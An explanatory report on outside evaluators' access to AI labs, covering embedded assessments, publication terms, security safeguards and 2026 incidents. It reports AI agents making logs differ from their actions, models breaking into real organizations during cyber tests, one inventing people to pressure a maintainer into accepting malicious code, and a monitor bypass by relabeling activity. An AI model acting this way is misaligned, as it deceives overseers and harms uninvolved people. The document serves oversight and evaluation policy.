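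OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Most outside evaluations take place shortly before a release, so outside assessors might never have evaluated this model. OpenAI also reported that less than 0.1 percent of internal activity went unmonitored, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests where the incident began. A high overall coverage figure therefore does not guarantee that the most dangerous activity is monitored.

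Anthropic later disclosed three cases like OpenAI's, in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, the press reported a similar case at Meta.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, took part as a METR contractor. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but needed six.

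Three people had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The team estimated that about 10 percent of the activity of the agents under review was missing from the transcripts, and that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, those agents had used techniques that made the log differ from what they had done.

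The team asked OpenAI how it had compiled the data and requested fuller transcripts. OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that the team could deal with problems in earlier drafts. But the team could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data.

OpenAI also limited the period under review. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the team to look only at July 7 to 13, when many of the key events occurred, although the published report gives its scope as June 26 to July 13. Both periods end on July 13, so for OpenAI's response after that date, readers have to rely mainly on the company's own 37-page account, published on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report.

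According to The Decoder, METR has since said that in a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for signs that similar behavior had occurred earlier. During the six-day visit, the investigators could question staff and read incomplete transcripts, but they could not use the model. Their report is good evidence about how the agents cooperated and weaker evidence about why the model was inclined to behave that way.

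### Two pledges in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI also pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access at his company, in an announcement that Mowshowitz dates to September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to as much.

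Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that commitment by doing far less than either chief executive had promised. OpenAI later said its pilot fulfilled its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign of retreat.

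Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published the priorities and principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. The document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, centers on the safety case. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, including the argument's assumptions and remaining uncertainties. Assessors would check whether the evidence was sound and whether staff had kept to the conditions. OpenAI expected to divide this work among several assessors by expertise, and did so two months later.

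### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic named its first partner within days of the essay. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), dated September 18, announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

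METR's arrangement went further. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove some sensitive information from their reports.

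The October update also lists Accenture and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, as evaluators, and mentions early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. It describes only METR's team as having employee-like access. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. It is unclear whether Accenture, a consulting firm that helps clients deploy AI, can meet that standard as easily as METR can.

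The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Testing a finished model could not have answered that question, because the evidence lies in how the staff work. METR calls the assessment "high-access", and it is the best sign so far that Anthropic has kept the main part of its promise, although the company withheld much of the underlying evidence from the published version. Access may not be the only bottleneck. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, is quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

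### What OpenAI agreed to

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) and conversations with the staff responsible.

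Each organization studies its own subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned investigation into whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. A team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

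METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the table below leaves it out.

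| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Models and systems | Documents and data | Access to employees | Who approves people and extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks | Part of the live monitoring of agents | Internal information gathered for METR's four-company report | Interviews for the same report | A one-off agreement between the two |
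| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people for six days | No use of the model involved | Transcripts and message-board entries | Questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data | OpenAI, which agreed to two extra visits |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with no end date | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Deep access to internal information | Direct conversations, in Anthropic's description of the role | Anthropic grants the permissions |
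| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, monitoring systems | Relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training | A pre-approved list, others on request | OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Checkpoints from one large training run | Samples of the model's behavior in that run, monitoring records | As the work requires | METR sets priorities within the access agreed |
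| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with unedited reasoning | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Not among the published terms | OpenAI approves each person and each request |

If all six members of Apollo's team work full time, their four months total roughly 500 working days, compared with 15 in the March pilot and 18 in the Hugging Face investigation. Even OpenAI's restricted programs therefore greatly expand outside scrutiny.

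### "Employee-like access"

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Critics who spoke to NPR made the same point about the whole program. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

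The rule about employees matters because an engineer can mention over lunch that a test has been broken for a month, which nobody would have thought to request a file about. Employees are less likely to start such conversations if they know that management will hear of them. Messages between colleagues are also useful because they record doubts that may never reach a formal report.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list, and can ask OpenAI for an official statement about things they hear informally. Ahmad called the access deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

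The reply is partly right. Anthropic had said the same about standards two months earlier, and the closest thing to a standard, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, does not bind any lab. There are also good reasons to begin with a narrow trial. But the missing standard can't explain the gap between the program and Altman's promise, because the benchmark he chose already existed inside OpenAI. The company knows which systems its own risk assessors can open and whom they can talk to, so it could have given outsiders the same permissions, or listed the differences and explained each one.

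"Employee-like" is a loose phrase, because employees at a large company have different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues define it more tightly as access comparable to that of staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. METR's team at Anthropic comes close to that standard, but the OpenAI pilots do not. Mowshowitz calls the four assessors good picks and is glad the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but he hopes the pilot leads to what Altman promised.

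### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues, five of whom work at the research group GovAI, wrote their paper after the pledges but before most of these arrangements. They identify seven choices that a lab and its evaluators have to make.

| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
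| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the lab chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All settled in advance |
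| What becomes public? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | Detailed reports at least quarterly |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board |

The paper covers three areas because they are central to the risks of a lab's internal use of AI, evaluators can probably assess them soon, and outsiders can't examine them properly without employee-like access. The Hugging Face incident involved all three areas. The model was inclined to misbehave, the monitors didn't detect the incident, and the controls failed to contain it.

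The authors want evaluators to examine every step of monitoring, from an agent's action to a human decision, because a monitor that catches every dangerous action is of little use if a later filter discards the flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its own monitoring, in which software summarizes flagged activity and people review it.

The argument about alignment depends on when a model is tested. A model can show a worrying tendency halfway through training and then stop showing it, either because the tendency has gone or because the model no longer expresses it openly. An assessor who tests only the finished model can't tell which happened. During one stage of training of OpenAI's o3, for instance, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. An assessor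 with access to the intermediate checkpoints could see when the change began and look for its cause in the training data.

Security controls are the least tested of the three. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had covered them. Labs have reason to be cautious, since a description of how a lab contains its agents would help an attacker. But none of the four projects in OpenAI's program, as OpenAI describes them, is mainly about the restrictions on internal agents, even though the agents reached Hugging Face because those restrictions failed.

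### Why parity, and why continuously

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as comparable employees because no single source of information is reliable alone. Documents can describe a process that nobody follows, staff can be mistaken about their own systems, and a live test shows what happened but not why. An evaluator who has all three can check each against the others and is more likely to notice that something is missing. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them, whereas Transluce's agreement leaves the decision to OpenAI.

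The paper acknowledges that parity has drawbacks. Employees who know that outsiders are reading a channel may move their franker discussions elsewhere, which would leave both the lab and the evaluators without a useful record. Testing live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and preparing documents takes lawyers' time.

The case for continuous assessment is that a lab's systems change too fast for occasional visits. Labs often deploy new models internally, give agents new tools and rearrange their monitoring, so a finding from March may no longer hold in June. Many of the key events of the Hugging Face incident fell within one week. If evaluators visited for three weeks in every 13, a week-long incident that began at random would overlap with a visit only about 30 percent of the time (4 of 13 possible starting weeks). Visits are more useful than that figure suggests, since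 evaluators can find a weakness before anything exploits it.

A permanent team also doesn't have to start over for each review. It already has contracts, laptops and clearances, understands the software, and can check whether the lab fixed what an earlier report criticized. A lab that decides each time whether to invite a review may choose moments when it expects favorable findings.

Other industries already have outside inspectors on site. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and American bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. These inspectors have government authority, which AI evaluators lack.

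In 2009, at the New York Federal Reserve's request, the Columbia professor David Beim reviewed its supervision of large banks and found that its examiners had been too deferential. People who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the staff do. To guard against this, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings. Rotating the embedded staff would help too, but the team would lose some of the familiarity that makes a permanent team useful.

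Few organizations can do this work, and METR is now committed at both companies. The paper accepts scheduled reviews of flexible length, with extra reviews after serious incidents, as a temporary substitute where a continuous presence isn't yet possible. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are fixed periods, so Anthropic's open-ended arrangement is again stronger by this standard. The paper also discusses unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use to see ordinary conditions, but says labs are unlikely to volunteer for them.

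### Four contracts and no institution

The four agreements do not create an intermediary institution. Each assessor will report on the access it received, as an intermediary would, but OpenAI decides who comes in and what they see, and none of the four assessors can admit anyone else. The lecturer and the doctoral student with a question about deliberate underperformance still have nobody to apply to, even though Apollo and Transluce will be working on site with the models those two researchers need.

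The result is similar under Guston's criteria for a boundary organization. The assessors will produce reports with the help of OpenAI's staff, which meets the criteria of joint outputs and participation from both sides. The arrangement lacks accountability to both sides, because a contract ties each assessor to OpenAI, while outside researchers have no board seat, no vote and no way to complain except in public.

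Separate contracts do have advantages. Four teams with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem, and OpenAI will find it hard to dismiss a problem that two of them find independently. The terms can also differ, so outsiders can compare them and ask why one assessor got something another did not. If the company captured one team, the others could still report honestly.

But the contracts weaken the assessors' bargaining position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one credible assessor is worth 10 to a lab, and that a second adds 4, a third 2 and a fourth 1. All four want to read internal messages, which the lab would count as a loss of 5. If one assessor threatens to leave, the lab lets it go, because losing it means a loss of only 1. If all four negotiate together, the lab could lose 17, so it has good reason to agree. Real assessors are not interchangeable, and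 losing METR might hurt OpenAI more than losing another. A joint walkout would also leave no outside assessors inside the lab. Still, the example shows why four respected organizations could each accept terms that all of them would like to change.

A shared body could negotiate one agreement for all four organizations, with a fixed list of permissions and a rule that the lab must justify any exception. It could also divide the work so that every important area was examined. OpenAI currently sets the boundaries between the projects, and no outsider is responsible for noticing that the restrictions on agents have been left out. The body could also approve assessors itself and reserve some time on each project for questions from researchers outside those organizations.

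METR's four-company exercise early in 2026 is the closest existing model. METR put the same questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so readers could compare the answers and no company could claim harsher treatment than its rivals. But the companies took part voluntarily, METR chose its own questions and staff, and outside researchers had no formal say. The AI Evaluator Forum represents evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum represents labs. A body whose board both groups had to approve would be closer to the Health Effects Institute than anything now operating in AI.

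Such a body would take longer to set up than a bilateral contract, and if the labs captured it, they would gain influence over all the assessments at once. It would also hold sensitive knowledge about several competitors in one place. METR already faces a version of this problem because it has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company would let a shared assessor see much unless it trusted the barriers between the assessor's teams.

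## Protecting secrets and containing models while outsiders work

Barriers between an assessor's teams are one of many safeguards a lab may demand before granting access. A lab has good reason to refuse outside researchers if it can't limit what they copy or what its model does during their tests. The most detailed public list of such safeguards is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank.

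### From the background check to the next job

Suppose an intermediary has admitted the lecturer and the doctoral student, who want to test whether an unreleased model underperforms on purpose. Vetting would first check their identity, funding and computer security. This makes the lab less likely to admit a thief, or someone who wants the model's help with a weapon, but it also causes delay and favors people whose employers have a security department. Vetting does little to prevent carelessness. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

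Next, the pair sign a confidentiality agreement, so the lab can take legal action if they reveal what they learn. The RUSI report suggests adding a duty to destroy data afterward, a ban on logging outputs in a way that could train a copycat model, and a deadline, set in hours, for telling the developer about dangerous abilities. Such terms deter people who could lose their careers more than they deter spies. The duty to destroy data also makes findings harder to check, because the team can no longer show its transcripts to anyone who doubts its results.

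The pair then receive accounts that give access only to what the project needs and expire on a fixed date. These restrictions limit the damage if someone steals a password, which is a danger because attackers often reach companies through their partners. In 2025, intruders stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce records, and copied large volumes of customer data. But narrow permissions make it hard to follow up unexpected results. Query limits make it harder to imitate a model from its answers, but they also weaken a study. With 5,000 queries, the pair would have about a 61 percent chance of missing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

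For more sensitive work, the lab can require researchers to use a supervised room, or a remote environment that displays results but blocks downloads. Either makes it hard to copy weights and documents, and a supervisor in the room can also stop people from photographing the screen. Researchers who can't travel can't use the room. In both settings, researchers may be unable to use their own software, which is mainly a problem for those who study a model's internals rather than only send prompts.

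The system logs what the outside researchers do so that the lab can spot a stolen account or trace a leak. But the lab's staff can also see from the logs what the researchers suspect but haven't yet proved, and the lab could train its next model to pass the specific tests they are running. An intermediary could reduce this problem by keeping the logs itself and showing the lab only entries that suggest a security breach.

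A person or a program has to check every file before it leaves. A size limit protects weights well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so under a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to remove it. The same limit would severely restrict some research. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a full record of its activations takes two megabytes per token. The daily limit would cover 500 tokens, or about a page of text, so researchers would have to do their analysis inside the secure environment and take out only the results.

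A size limit can't catch a trade secret that fits in one sentence, so a person also has to read material before it leaves. If that person works for the lab, the lab sees the findings early and may be tempted to hold them back. So the check should cover only specified secrets and hazards, and any redaction of the report should go through a separate process.

Finally, a cooling-off period would bar the pair from working for a rival lab for some months after the project. This would reduce the risk that they carry know-how from one company to another, and secrets about training methods lose value quickly, so even a short wait could help. But few people can do this work, and a student can't easily turn down a job and go six months without pay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also voids most agreements that stop people from working for competitors. A milder version would let evaluators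 keep their jobs but delay their assignment to a rival lab's models.

### Running an analysis without seeing the weights

Some tools reduce how much a lab has to trust outside researchers. With remote execution, a researcher writes code using a harmless stand-in, such as a small public model, and then submits the code. The lab or an intermediary approves it and runs it on the real model, and the researcher receives only the result.

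A secure enclave adds protection from the hardware. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. An evaluation in an enclave goes through four steps:

1. The lab encrypts its weights, and the evaluator encrypts its test questions.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running.
3. Each side checks that this is the software both approved, then releases its decryption key to the enclave.
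4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

The evaluator never sees the weights, and the lab never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to answer them.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds such tools, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of a secret one, so it showed that the procedure works but not how well it would work for a frontier model. The hardware need not be slow. In 2024, engineers at Phala Network, a company that sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chip. They tested models small enough to run on one chip, but a frontier model runs on many, so the enclave must also protect the connections between chips.

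Staff time is probably the larger cost. Somebody has to adapt the lab's software, inspect the researcher's code and judge whether the results reveal too much. Anthropic found its usage-data pilot slow and expensive, although that pilot dealt with conversations, not weights. Researchers also lose time because they can't look inside the enclave when something fails. Enclaves are therefore better suited to fixed tests that an evaluator will repeat on many models than to open-ended exploration.

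### The RUSI taskforce's map of risks

The RUSI taskforce tried to work out which safeguards each kind of access requires. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 for evaluators, AI engineers, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, some of them from frontier labs. The 39 experts who contributed included Robert Trager, Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen, who had already proposed ways to widen access. Google supported the project. The report covers closed models and private evaluators, but not regulators.

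Hurel and colleagues describe seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the lab built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone tampers with the model, for instance by adding a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards.
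- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material leaks by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account keeps working after the project ends.

They treat weaponization, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks. A matrix rates each risk as low, medium or high for each kind of access. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

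| Access to | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Safety bypass |
| Internals, to read | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Internals, to change | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponization, access persistence |
| Settings, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
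| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

In the matrix, every kind of access carries some risk, and permission to change a model's internals carries the most. The label "white-box" covers both reading and changing internals, but the matrix supports treating them as separate permissions. A lab could let a researcher read activations and still forbid any change to the model. The ratings are expert judgments, though, and many of the supporting examples come from ordinary cybercrime rather than evaluations. They are meant to be indicative, and evaluators and labs are meant to replace them with evidence from real projects.

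They recommend that the field agree on terms, perhaps starting with the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. They also recommend common standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access, with help from cybersecurity specialists and agreed procedures for incidents. Finally, they want the field to share information about security failures and revise the matrix as evidence accumulates. These recommendations don't argue against giving outsiders closer access. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May event on the taskforce's work concluded that access through an API was no longer adequate for advanced models.

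In their framework, Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own but concentrate on what people might do with access, deliberately or by mistake. This gap became obvious within months. For tools and outside connections, they rate only two risks in their matrix and leave weaponization blank. They also make developers responsible for every technical safeguard, although evaluators often run tests on their own systems.

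### Models that went beyond the test

In July 2026, labs and evaluators discovered that models had used an internet connection to act against real people and organizations during cyber tests. Some of these incidents happened as early as April. In each case, the model was doing a "capture-the-flag" task, which involves breaking into a simulated network and finding a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so they could measure what the model could do.

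After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. All six runs used a test environment belonging to Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation company. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

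In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and a model accessed several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it. In the third, a model identified its target as real and stopped. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also exploited a real website from Irregular's environment, again because of matching names.

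AISI deliberately gave the models internet access because it wanted to know what they could do with the resources of a real attacker. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against people or organizations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

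The activity began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed it on July 28, when a general alarm flagged unusual traffic, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute had no dedicated monitoring of the agents as they worked. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

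### What the institute and the labs changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised live monitoring, better test design and tighter control of internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on October 1, reports that AISI had made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

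Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a large security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company now asks every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that correspond closely to what went wrong. It says it follows these practices itself.

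| What went wrong in the tests | What Anthropic now asks of testers |
|---|---|
| A connection was open by mistake | No internet by default, and a check of the isolation before every evaluation |
| Models could not reach the target or finish the task | Confirmation that the task can be solved |
| Prompts described the environment wrongly or set no limits | Clear limits, in the form of instructions such as "You should not access the internet" |
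| Staff discovered the activity too late | A live monitor that alerts a person and ends the run |

Before the real evaluation starts, testers must also have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will work out together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access, reduced safeguards and monitoring in outside tests. It also promised to bring evaluators, other labs and government institutes together to improve shared practices. Irregular paused its tests, added safeguards and began writing guidance for others.

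Written limits are the weakest of these measures because they work only if the model follows them. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using permissions that staff can quickly revoke. AISI (2026) similarly concluded in its October follow-up that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

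### Whether access narrowed

Access to cyber tests narrowed for several weeks, and testers who want an open internet connection now have to justify it. The incidents are harder to link to a wider retreat. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The model was at first available only to American organizations. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, even though its pause on the riskiest cyber tests was still in force.

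Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test either company's new models. The main reason seems to have been a request from the US government. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the government had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI and dropped the request in October. None of these reports shows that the July incident prompted the request.

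The incidents widened access in one respect. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the break-ins from Irregular's environment. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, whereas METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI lasted six days. It also gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with the investigators.

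### Do tighter rules weaken the tests?

The first argument for tighter rules is that they protect people who never agreed to take part, such as the software maintainer and the owners of the 15 systems. An evaluator has no right to expose strangers to an attack just to learn whether a model can carry one out. Carelessness also hurts other researchers, because a lab may cut off uninvolved evaluators after one bad incident.

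Several of Anthropic's requirements should also improve the research. Researchers learn little about a model's skill from an impossible task. If a prompt wrongly tells a model that it has no internet access, it is hard to tell whether the model attacked a real company knowingly or believed it was still in a simulation. Anthropic was still trying to establish this a month later. Correcting such mistakes takes work but doesn't reduce scrutiny.

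Cutting off internet access and stopping runs early limit what researchers can learn. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. During its accident, AISI saw autonomy and deception appear in the real world without specific prompting, more clearly than it ever had before. A monitor that ended the run at the first violation would have protected the maintainer, but it might have hidden how far the model would go.

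Evaluators can recover some of that information with a simulated internet. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then used a second model to simulate the outside systems. The first model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies, without putting any real system at risk. But a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation. In Irregular's environment, models sometimes continued an attack because they had concluded that the real internet was part of the exercise. A simulated attack is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if it had identified the target as real.

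The requirements also affect who can do the testing and who controls it. A large evaluator can attack its own test environment for days and monitor every run, but a small university team probably can't. An intermediary could run one well-defended environment for many teams and pay outside security specialists to attack it. Under Anthropic's current arrangement, the company being tested helps decide how realistic the test may be. An intermediary could instead rule on requests for internet access, and the lab would have the right to raise specific dangers.

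On balance, the containment rules are justified, because most of them impose little burden and the failures had victims. Their scope should stay narrow. Anthropic wrote its practices for cyber tests of models with reduced safeguards, and the lecturer and the student need neither hacking tasks nor the internet to study deliberate underperformance. Their model still needs protection against theft and misuse, because it never refuses a request. But a lab that turned them away because of these incidents would have to explain how the incidents relate to their work.

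## Reports, redactions and other joint outputs

An outside assessment has to produce something both sides can use, which for AI labs is usually a report. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March 2026, it found that the monitors covered only activity that other software had labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one setting was enough to relabel an agent's activity and bypass the monitors. METR also found a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours, as Charnock and colleagues recount in their September paper. METR described both flaws in its public report on four companies.

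Anthropic got a fix, and METR got a result it could publish. A report like this also gives a lab credibility, which the lab loses if it redacts too much. Researchers who publish a trade secret probably won't be invited back. The publication terms determine how much each side gives up, and both sides have to agree on them before anyone knows the findings.

### From draft to publication

Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed how the report on their six-week pilot will be published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Transluce tests whether models deceive the software that grades their work, and finds deception in 8 percent of runs with a model OpenAI uses only internally and in 1 percent of runs with a released model. Suppose also that OpenAI's own tests missed the deception in both models.

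The finding can be lost before anyone writes it up. Transluce may need transcripts beyond those in the agreement to confirm the 8 percent, and OpenAI decides whether to supply them. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can publish the refusal, but the finding will remain unconfirmed.

Transluce has editorial control over the draft report, but its staff may still be tempted to leave out a damaging result while the terms of the 2027 assessment are unsettled.

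The agreement bars Transluce from publishing anything about how internal-only models performed, so the report omits the 8 percent figure but keeps the 1 percent figure. Readers would underestimate the problem inside the company even if every sentence in the report were true.

OpenAI receives the report before its release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Its internal tests are not public, so it could ask Transluce to delete the explanation of why those tests did not detect the deception. Readers would then have a conclusion without the evidence for it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a long dispute could delay the report until after OpenAI has replaced the model.

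The committee will also receive the complete findings, including the 8 percent. This is a safeguard because its members oversee the company. But the committee is part of the organization under assessment, and outsiders can't see what it does with the information.

The ban on results from internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms. Under METR and Redwood's terms, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. They could publish what they learned about the Hugging Face incident, which came mainly from an internal-only model, only because OpenAI left it in. The lecturer and the doctoral student, who want to study deliberate underperformance in an unreleased model, could not publish their results under Transluce's rule.

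OpenAI has some reason for the ban, because competitors can learn what the company is about to sell from test results on an unreleased model. Delaying publication would protect that secret nearly as well. The contract could let Transluce publish when the model is released or after six months, whichever is sooner, so that results can still come out if OpenAI never releases the model.

### Apollo's different terms

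Apollo Research negotiated separately with OpenAI and got different terms. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect a model's attempts at subversion. The table compares Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, with those Transluce announced.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may ask to remove | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
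| Stated protection for bad news | Editorial control | Editorial reasons alone don't count: a finding can't go "simply because" it is unfavorable |
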